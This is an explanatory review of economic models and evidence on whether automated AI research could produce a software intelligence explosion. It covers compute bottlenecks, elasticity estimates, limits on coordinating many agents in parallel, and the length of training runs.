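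Task length is a reasonable guide to difficulty. Anthropic's *Economic Research* found that in ordinary use, too, Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. But METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. Of the 16 kinds of "messiness" METR checks for, the average task has about three, and none has more than eight. An agent's horizon on such tasks could double several times without much progress on open-ended work, which *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues is still hard for agents.

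The model also leaves out compute for training and experiments. New abilities normally come from training a new AI system, but in Tadepalli's model they arrive as technology improves, without taking chips away from the automated researchers. Tadepalli describes the paper as a theory of what AI labour could contribute, rather than a full account of compute's role.

### If judgement does not get easier

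Choosing what to work on may take little time. A research leader might spend an hour deciding which of two projects gets the chips, and an AI with a week-long horizon might still choose badly. Suppose 2% of research hours go to decisions like this and AI never learns to make them. The human-only share can't fall below 2%, so capability returns eventually drop to zero, however long the horizon becomes.

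Research could still speed up enormously before that happened. With 2% of tasks left to humans, output is limited to 50 times its old level if σ is 0, and 2,500 times if σ is 0.5. This speedup would not technically be an explosion, but it might be hard to distinguish from one while it was happening.

These limits assume that everyone whose old work has been automated can move to the remaining tasks, which is doubtful for tasks that need judgement. If ten research leaders make all the important choices and are already fully occupied, automating the other 990 jobs doesn't give them more time. If σ is also 0, research doesn't speed up at all. In practice, AI could help by preparing better evidence for each decision, but the gain would be much smaller than simple arithmetic gives.

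AI might also learn judgement, but more slowly than other work. With Tadepalli's other inputs at their central values, capability returns stay above 1 as long as each doubling of the horizon automates at least 23% of the remaining human-only work, or 49% if σ is 0. A high average rate isn't enough, because the work that is automated most slowly eventually makes up most of what is left. If AI takes over coding quickly but judgement very slowly, the rate for judgement eventually determines whether returns stay above 1. TasteVal doesn't establish that rate for research as a whole, because it supplies the problem and the score.

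The model could also understate how much AI judgement could speed up research. It counts an AI that chooses research directions much better than any human only as more efficient at a task people can already do. It therefore leaves out the kind of explosion the AI Futures Project describes, in which research taste far beyond the human range drives progress.

### Discoveries out of reach

In Tadepalli's model, work that AI can't do delays the rest. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest it may instead remain undone until people get to it. They compare possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while agents pick faster and more cheaply but only up to a certain height.

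Suppose a training method has 100 possible improvements and agents can find 40 of them. Working alone, the agents stop with 60 left. If people have already found half of each kind, 50 remain, of which 20 are within the agents' reach. The agents find those 20 and stop with 30 left. People then carry on, finding the same fraction of what remains each month as they did before the agents arrived. In symbols, the share of improvements left is

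a × e^(−H − M) + (1 − a) × e^(−H)

where a is the share within the agents' reach, and H and M measure how much searching humans and machines have done. However large M becomes, the second term doesn't change.

Agents therefore produce a jump in progress and then stall until a better model can go further. Running the same agent twice doesn't produce twice as much progress. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could add between a week and a month of a professional's work to a well-optimised algorithm. They expect overall progress to be smoother, because companies release models often and each human discovery can open up new opportunities for agents.

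Their evidence mostly predates the latest models, but it fits the pattern. In researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent tried about 700 changes over two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time to train a small language model by around 11%. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking. Most adjusted settings, and some only changed the random seed.

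Public contests also show no obvious lasting acceleration. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear change in the pace of records for NanoGPT or for CIFAR-10, a similar contest in image recognition, although both include contributions from language models. It calls this somewhat puzzling because agents have done well on individual optimisation problems. The apple-picking model offers one explanation. METR estimates that people have put about 40 working weeks into the NanoGPT contest, so a jump worth one week would barely show.

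A self-sustaining loop is still possible if each discovery helps build agents that can make harder ones. This requires enough undiscovered improvements just beyond the agents' current reach. Each doubling of the agents' time horizon has to lead to improvements that more than double the horizon of the next generation. If there is a gap with no improvements within the agents' reach, people have to make the discoveries that bridge it. Nobody knows where those gaps are, though Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to struggle more with pretraining, where testing an idea is slow and expensive, than with prompts and scaffolds.

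The two models differ on what extra efficiency would achieve. Tadepalli expects the number of AI researchers to be the main constraint, so cheaper copies are valuable. For Cunningham and Shetty, agents are already plentiful, and more copies of the same AI model soon stop finding improvements. A company could test this by giving one AI model several times its usual budget on a fresh problem. If it stopped finding improvements early while a newer model kept finding more, the range of improvements a model can find would matter more than the number of copies. In the NanoGPT contest, Claude Fable 5 got much closer to the human record than Opus 4.8, which is some evidence for this view but doesn't show how far many more copies of Opus 4.8 would have got.

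*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that progress could surge and then slow. If AI can improve only one of two training steps that use equal amounts of compute, it can save at most half of the total compute. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can make it at most twice as fast. AI progress could therefore come in "growth spurts", each ending when the part that AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

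Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, instead of adding up tasks. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, but it was getting stronger. The 9% figure is rough, and it relies on the speedup in engineering as a guide to the speedup in research, which is doubtful if engineering is the easiest part for AI to do.

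## Whether a fixed supply of compute would stop the acceleration

Better software lets a company run more automated researchers, but the company still has the same chips for testing their ideas. It has to test the ideas because no theory reliably predicts how a change to the training recipe will affect a large model, and most changes don't help. Karpathy's agent, for example, tried about 700 changes and kept about 20.

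Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for experiments, and each experiment needs 100 of them for a day. It can run 100 experiments a day. If its human staff came up with 300 ideas a day and its AI researchers come up with 300,000, it can pick experiments from a much better list, but it can still run only 100 a day.

Some questions need a minimum number of runs, however well the experiments are chosen. Suppose a new recipe lowers a model's error by 0.3%, while a different random starting point typically moves the error by 0.5%. To detect the improvement at two standard errors, the company has to train the model about 22 times with each recipe. A clever researcher might need fewer runs, for example by giving both recipes the same random starting points so that some of the noise cancels out. The dispute about compute is over how much such methods can reduce the number of runs needed.

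### A ceiling on speed

Economists have a standard formula for output that depends on labour and machinery. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, so ρ is 0 when σ is 1 and negative when σ is below 1.

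If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards 0 as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could make software progress at most 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, times as fast as it is today. The table gives the speed for other values of ρ, with equal weights and today's compute.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
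|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

The ceiling rises steeply as ρ approaches 0, so a small error in ρ changes it greatly. The early speedup is much less sensitive to ρ, and with ten times the labour, every row except the top one gives a speed between 2.4 and 3.2. The ceiling also depends on the weights. With ρ at −0.4, it is 2.8 if compute has two thirds of the weight and 16 if compute has one third.

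The value of −0.4 comes from Oberfield and Raval, who in 2014 estimated σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI used it to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI arrived at the tenfold figure, but a simple calculation gives a similar result. At the ceiling, research effort stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, progress falls back to today's pace once software is about nine times as efficient.

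### Borrowing a number from factories

Economic estimates of ρ generally range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Forethought gives several reasons to distrust these estimates here. One is that the studies typically compare workplaces whose ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would multiply that ratio by thousands or more, far beyond the range in which anyone has tested the formula.

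Most of the studies also look at effects within a year or so. Over decades, labour and capital seem to replace each other more easily, with ρ near 0, perhaps because businesses invent ways of working that suit whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might make this adjustment in days or weeks. That is plausible for how a company organises its experiments, but less so if discovering a better way of working takes a lot of compute.

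In principle, enough automated researchers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, using no experiment compute. Davidson offers this only as a toy example. The researchers would themselves run on chips, and doing the arithmetic this way would take far more chips than running the experiment.

A more serious problem is that the factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AIs doing research would also become smarter and faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, which is about the most the formula allows with ρ at −0.4, even with unlimited labour. Either the formula's ceiling is too low or the researchers were too optimistic, and the survey is too small to show which.

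Davidson's own view rests mostly on a judgement about how high the ceiling is. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is an intuition about conditions nobody has experienced, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could say the ceiling really is low.

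### What four AI companies bought

It would be better to estimate σ from AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data cover 27 company-years, and the longest record, DeepMind's, runs from 2014 to 2024.

The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company should increase its compute per employee by σ%. Whitfill and Wu plotted compute per employee against relative prices, both as logarithms, and took the slope as their estimate of σ. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which about doubled when they allowed for errors in the data. On this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute imposes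 no ceiling.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments comparable in size to the company's largest models, so the useful input is the number of near-frontier experiments rather than the raw amount of compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

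A hypothetical example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay level, the price of compute falls by 90%, the largest training run grows 1,000-fold, and a company ends up with 380 times as much compute per employee.

| | Counting raw compute | Counting frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Change in price | 10 times cheaper | 100 times more expensive |
| Change in amount per employee | 380 times as much | 0.38 times as many |
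| Implied σ | 2.58 | 0.21 |

In the first column, when compute gets cheaper, the company buys so much more that its spending shifts heavily away from staff, as it would if compute could easily replace them. In the second column, each experiment costs 100 times as much, but the company runs only about 60% fewer experiments per employee, as if it can't do without them.

One reason to prefer the frontier version, as Whitfill and Wu point out, is that allowing for the size of training runs changed the estimate a great deal, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But the frontier version's data is worse. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so the paper assumes that it is always a third of training compute, a ratio based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. It also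 puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the fact that this version accounts for 98% of the variation is little evidence in its favour. Denain and Wu later found that OpenAI spent most of its R&D compute on things other than final training runs, which makes the ratio look even less reliable.

The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor. The raw-compute estimate stays well above 1 in most of the paper's checks. It is 2.30 for DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, and 1.49 for the years from 2020. But when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling. That ceiling would be very high, at around 300 times today's speed with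 equal weights.

Both researchers later worked on the September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which still treats compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck but leaves open how strong that bottleneck would be.

### Slower progress without a ceiling

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find over time. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed human staff could set off an explosion without any AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

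If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but compute still holds research back. Better software adds AI researchers but no chips, so only the labour part of the research input grows. Research therefore accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's share is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts compute's share at about two thirds, and estimates yearly growth of 1.1 log points in software efficiency, 1.3 in compute and 0.85 in labour. These figures give an r of about 0.96. Multiplying that by labour's share of about one third gives 0.32, which is too low to meet the condition.

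That is a far bigger deduction than Forethought made. Davidson and Houlden lowered r only from 4 to 3 to account for experiment compute no longer growing. Much of the disagreement about whether software progress alone can cause an intelligence explosion is therefore about the size of this adjustment, even among people who don't believe in a hard ceiling.

### When experiments get cheaper too

All these calculations assume a fixed supply of experiments. Forethought objects that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level, a company can test twice as many ideas on models of that level.

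A fixed supply of compute may not stop the acceleration if more efficient software also lets researchers run more experiments. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency, A, doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. The ratio between them never changes, so it doesn't matter how easily one could replace the other (σ). Research effort grows in proportion to A, as it did when labour was the only input, so progress speeds up if r is above 1. A ceiling of 5.7 times today's speed would still apply at first, but it would double each time software became twice as efficient.

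The argument holds only if efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for experiments as much as the compute needed to run models, and some gains don't. For example, a developer can train a model for longer so that it takes less compute to run. This allows more automated researchers, but the extra training leaves less compute for experiments. If the compute needed per experiment falls more slowly than the compute needed per researcher, experiments become the scarce input again, though they limit progress less than if the compute per experiment never fell.

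The sceptic's best answer is that experiments on old models, which take little compute, stop being informative. To improve its best model, a company may need tests that use, say, 1% of the compute of its largest training run. If so, better software wouldn't let a company with a fixed stock of chips run more of these near-frontier tests, because it improves the large run and the test equally, and each test still takes 1% of the large run's compute.

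### Small tests and large models

Davidson replies that researchers might not need tests of that size, since they could run a series of smaller ones and extrapolate. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their frontier model. If a company can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. A one-off improvement like this doesn't make progress self-sustaining, because the number of experiments then stops growing again. But if AI researchers could learn from tests a tenth of the size that human researchers need, the ceiling would still rise from 5.7 to 57 times today's speed.

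Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls the reliability of small tests a crux of the debate about a software explosion. If the most important improvements show up only in large models, more careful reasoning about small models may not find them. Epoch AI also sees improvements that depend on scale, such as the transformer, as a compute bottleneck. Anthropic's weak-to-strong project had a similar problem when one of its leading methods gave no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.

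Davidson offers a historical argument against a compute bottleneck. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If the number of these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently hasn't. This is evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim, but the number of researchers also rose over the period, and some of the measured progress may have come from old discoveries that became more valuable at larger scale.

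A company might also make progress without large experiments by stopping failing runs earlier, writing better scaffolds, or having models produce training data for their successors. Forethought argues that a fixed supply of compute would prevent an explosion only if it blocked every such approach, because a company needs only one that works. That is true, but the approach must also produce enough progress to sustain an explosion. Better scaffolds, for example, may stop helping once they make full use of a model's abilities.

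Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion despite limited compute, defined as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year with no new hardware. That is about 17 doublings, one every three weeks. A much slower acceleration would not meet this definition but could still be very disruptive. Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and so expects compute to matter little until research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. But with 1,000 times the labour, research would be 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0, so compute could matter fairly early even if Davidson is right about ρ.

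Experiments inside AI companies could narrow this down. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. If a team with a quarter of the usual chips did almost as well, that would be better evidence about σ than wages and chip prices are. But these experiments would measure human teams, and AI researchers might be better or worse at working with less compute.

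### If compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research. Adding researchers, human or AI, has no effect in this model, so a software explosion is impossible by assumption.

A model's time horizon then depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms. In the long run, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow together, this gives

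growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Both the horizon and compute had grown at roughly constant rates for years, so Whitfill and colleagues inferred that s is constant too. That makes the two growth rates proportional. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon, and a doubling that took seven months takes 14.

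To check that s is constant, they looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use much the same methods but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes in both families. The line flattened slightly at the top, perhaps because the larger models had too little training text for their size, and adjusting for this improved the fit. The check supports the link between training compute and horizons, but it doesn't test the more controversial assumption that researchers make no difference.

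For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks with 50% success | 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend |
| One-month tasks with 80% success | Seven years later than on the old trend |

The harder milestone is delayed more because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown. If doublings take 14 months instead of seven, a milestone four doublings away arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings away 56 months late.

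The forecast already looks too slow in one respect, because it starts from a seven-month doubling time and recent estimates are around four months or less. Anthropic also trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than outsiders had assumed. Neither fact refutes the model, which counts compute for experiments as well as training, and how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from extra compute is disputed. But if horizons kept doubling at the faster rate while total R&D compute grew no faster than before, Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule would be wrong. Their model is most useful for showing what happens if the compute bottleneck is severe. Progress would then continue for as long as companies could keep buying chips at the current pace, and if they slowed down, automated researchers would do little to make up for it.

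### When the supply of chips can grow

Outside the thought experiment, companies will keep adding chips, and each chip is worth more when the bottleneck is worse. In the formula, the speed of progress is proportional to compute when labour is practically unlimited. With ρ at −0.4, doubling the chips raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 11.3 times today's speed. A compute bottleneck would therefore give AI companies a strong reason to use their automated workers and their money to produce more compute.

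Better AI can add to compute by designing better chips, helping factories produce more of them, and earning money to pay for them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* treats software, chip technology and chip production as three separate feedback loops. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip technology loop about 65%, and the chip production loop about 80%. This fits the historical estimates of returns to research, which are higher for chips than for software. The hardware loops are slower, however, because manufacturing and installing chips takes time.

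Loops that are each too weak to produce acceleration can still produce it together. Cunningham and colleagues calculate each loop's strength by multiplying the percentage responses along it, then add the strengths together. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up new discoveries by 0.2% directly, by giving researchers more to build on, and by another 0.6% through better AI researchers. The total is 0.8, so progress slows down.

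Revenue can also speed up progress. If the same 1% improvement raises a company's revenue by 0.5%, the company might rent 0.5% more compute. If each extra 1% of compute speeds up discoveries by 0.6%, this loop contributes 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The total then rises from 0.8 to 1.1 and progress accelerates, although neither the software nor the money would have been enough alone.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for explosive growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the work in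 other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output in a finite time, within six years.

The 5% is striking because it suggests that a little automation elsewhere can be enough when software research is fully automated. However, Davidson and colleagues call the simulation simple, and the result holds up despite bottlenecks only if task automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti, who give weak links a larger role, get explosive growth only around 2060 even in their most dramatic case. The two results differ largely because of how quickly AI takes over the bottleneck tasks, which is among the hardest things to forecast.

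Ord points out that a singularity, in the sense of infinite growth, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because each round of improvement takes time. An AI might write a better training program in an afternoon, but a new chip has to be designed, produced and installed. The six-year figure is therefore better read as a forecast of very fast growth than of infinite growth.

The economic loop also works only if AI is useful outside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding better algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy would pay for. If AI improved mainly at AI research, as Reed thinks it might, revenue would rise slowly and pay for few extra chips. Investors hoping for later profits might cover the difference for a while. Cunningham and colleagues note that even then, a shortage of electricity or capital could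 slow the growth of compute.

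## Limits on working in parallel and on training time

A company with plenty of chips could run an enormous number of automated researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can already generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. They equate a human researcher's working day with about 500,000 tokens, so this would be enough for 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. (The estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert costs no more to run than current models.)

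However, millions of researchers wouldn't do millions of times the work of one. Many would have the same idea and test it separately unless they kept track of each other's work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that communication grows with the square of a team's size. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, while a million form about 500 billion. Coordinators could replace most of those conversations but would lose some detail when passing on results. Some steps also have to happen in order, because nobody can interpret an experiment before it has finished.

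Standard growth models represent these losses with an exponent, λ. Forethought sets it at 0.6 but acknowledges that there is no good evidence for that value. At 0.6, a million researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast as one, and a billion about 250,000 times as fast. Each extra researcher adds less than the last, but the total rises without limit, so enough researchers could make ten years of progress in an afternoon. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models only on growth rates of a few percent a year.

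### A ceiling on useful researchers

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that at any given moment there must be a ceiling on how fast R&D can raise productivity, however many people work on it. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers who want to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the ceiling by letting them run many of those tests at once.

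Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that helps people or machines divide research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results, such as the software Anthropic has built to coordinate teams of agents. The amount of useful research is then the smaller of the research effort available and the effort this technology can coordinate. If a company has 10 million automated researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, the other 9.9 million add nothing to its research.

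AI researchers have to learn from some attempts before choosing the next ones, because no company could have enough chips to try every possible model at once and keep the best. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. With current technology, a device that stored them all would be so big that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

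The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

1. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research, the standard conclusions hold.
2. If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
3. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

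Suppose that in the growth equation for software, λ is 1 and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.8. Suppose also that a company already has more automated researchers than it can coordinate. Each time software efficiency doubles, the company needs about 1.74 times as much useful research to keep the same growth rate.

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of efficiency | Change in the growth rate of software |
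|---|---|
| 2 times | 15% faster |
| 1.85 times | 6% faster |
| 1.74 times | No change |

In all three rows r is 1.25, which would normally imply an explosion. Historical estimates of r can't show which row applies if, as Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them. An r above 1 is not enough to predict an explosion, though an r below 1 would still rule one out on fixed inputs. Even so, Trammell expects that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

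### Why AI teams may be easier to enlarge

A new copy of an automated researcher can start with the same weights and context as an experienced one, so unlike a new human researcher, it needs no training or onboarding. Copies can also exchange code and complete experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together when machines take over the research. But this jump raises the limit only once. If the number of researchers keeps growing, the company has to keep finding better ways to coordinate them, and that is a research problem with the same limits on parallel work.

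Copies of one model also tend to think alike, which makes them more likely to duplicate each other's work. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project settled on similar ideas unless people gave them different starting directions. This problem may be fixable, since developers can alter a neural network much more freely than anyone can alter a brain, and could eventually train a team of models to be more varied than a human team.

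The ceiling also applies only to the number of researchers, so better research taste could still speed up progress without a larger team. AIs presumably won't leave to found rival companies, and according to some economic models, keeping them would help a great deal.

### Experiments with growing teams

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show when extra agents start to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. The history of the NanoGPT contest could also help show how much of the work can be done in parallel. Different agents could have found the improvements at the same time if each works without the others, but not if each depends on earlier ones.

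No published experiment seems to match this design exactly, but *Agensh* (2026) comes close for software engineering. Its agents had to reproduce existing programs, and their score was the share of tests the copy passed. On the document converter pandoc, one agent reached 34% in six hours, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 reached 55%. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. Some of this slowdown may come from harder remaining tests rather than poor coordination, and Trammell warns that an experiment has to separate the two.

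A team of 128 agents had passed 30% of pandoc's tests by the 30-minute check, while a team of eight first reached that level at the 90-minute check. With 16 times as many agents, the work went about three times as fast, which would correspond to a λ of roughly 0.4. The checks were too far apart to give a precise figure, and copying a known program is probably easier to divide among agents than research is.

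Results on AI research itself are mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three tasks but gained nothing on the fourth, which was to improve the training of a small language model. *AutoScientists* (2026) had more success with the same kind of task. Its agents formed separate teams for the model's architecture, the training schedule and the optimizer (the method for updating the model's weights), and found seven improvements of quite different kinds.

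The division of labour may explain the difference. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways of organising agents that speed up code for graphics chips. When agents shared their experience and had specialised roles, their code ran in 2% to 28% less time than code from agents working independently, and in 1% to 34% less time than code from agents that only shared experience. These ranges imply that sharing without roles was sometimes worse than not sharing, perhaps because it led the agents to the same idea.

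Good coordination needn't use much compute. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the agent that directs the others used at most 0.5% of the tokens, compared with 8% to 11% for the equivalent agent in a rival system. But Trammell's argument depends on how quickly the ceiling rises as coordination tools improve, and none of these experiments measures that.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

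A much larger team, of about 10,000 agents, has since solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents found the proof in 88 hours, sending each other 2.7 million messages and producing about 130 billion tokens. By Chan and colleagues' conversion, those tokens equal around a thousand years of human working days. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

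The problem was unusually easy to divide. Its official statement has four versions, two for proving that flows always stay smooth and two for proving that they can break down. OpenAI gave the two kinds to separate groups of agents and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Only one group had to succeed. The agents could write down partial results for others to use, and they didn't have to wait for a long training run to learn whether an idea worked.

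Some of the work still happened in sequence. About 100 agents first spent roughly 50 hours on the Euler equations, a related problem for fluids without viscosity. After they solved it, OpenAI moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this help. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

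The agents also didn't have to invent the overall approach. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's team and a rival team working on related problems both relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that departed radically from the usual methods. Having a promising strategy makes it easier to give thousands of agents useful work.

This is strong evidence that thousands of agents can work on one hard problem without interfering with each other too much to make progress. It doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents contributed, because OpenAI hasn't reported results for the same model with only 1,000. AI research would probably be harder to divide, since its experiments have to share a limited supply of chips and an improvement may stop working when somebody changes another part of the recipe.

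### Why training takes months

Even perfect coordination wouldn't shorten the time spent waiting for a computer. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent several weeks looking for better model designs. About 90% of that time went on training models or waiting in a queue for chips, so even if the agent had thought infinitely fast, it would have finished only about 10% sooner.

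The longest wait is for a new frontier model, which can take three months or more to train. A run that needs 10²⁶ operations would take 58 days on 50,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Doubling the number of chips could roughly halve that time, but adding more eventually brings little further speedup. Training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps, and each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Extra chips let the model process more text per step, but beyond a certain amount the additional text hardly improves the step. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue more generally in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that some problems require a chain of dependent computations that can't be split up efficiently.

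A company could improve its AI between long training runs. Eth and Davidson of Forethought suggest better scaffolds and prompts, shorter rounds of fine-tuning, and new ways to modify parts of an existing model. Chan and colleagues think that repeated improvements to one model could help, but that nobody knows how far this can go.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project shows that a model can be useful before its training ends. The company began training the model on August 28, started using it on the project four days later, and switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. It hasn't said whether the model was entirely new or started from an existing one, in which case the months of pretraining had already happened.

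### A better model or a faster run

If long runs remain necessary, a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten them. In Eth and Davidson's example, a run initially takes two months, and then better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The company has several options:

| Use of the gain | Length of the run | Effective compute, compared with the old model |
|---|---|---|
| All on a better model | 60 days | 30 times |
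| Split between the two | 20 days | 10 times |
| All on a faster run | 2 days | The same |

With the split, the company gets its new model 40 days sooner, but with only a third of the effective compute. Forethought estimates that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so a threefold reduction is equivalent to losing nearly six months of progress at that rate.

Shorter training runs produce worse models when progress is slow and better ones when it is fast. In 60 days, the company could do one long run or three 20-day runs, starting the last on day 40 with the methods it had discovered by then. The last model would be better than the one from the long run if those methods had made training more than three times as efficient since day 0. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it increases by a factor of only about 1.2 in 40 days, so the long run produces the better model. If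 progress is ten times as fast, efficiency increases about sevenfold in 40 days, and the last short run produces the better model by a wide margin. Eth and Davidson therefore expect companies to choose shorter runs during an intelligence explosion, because a model that took months to train would be out of date when it was finished.

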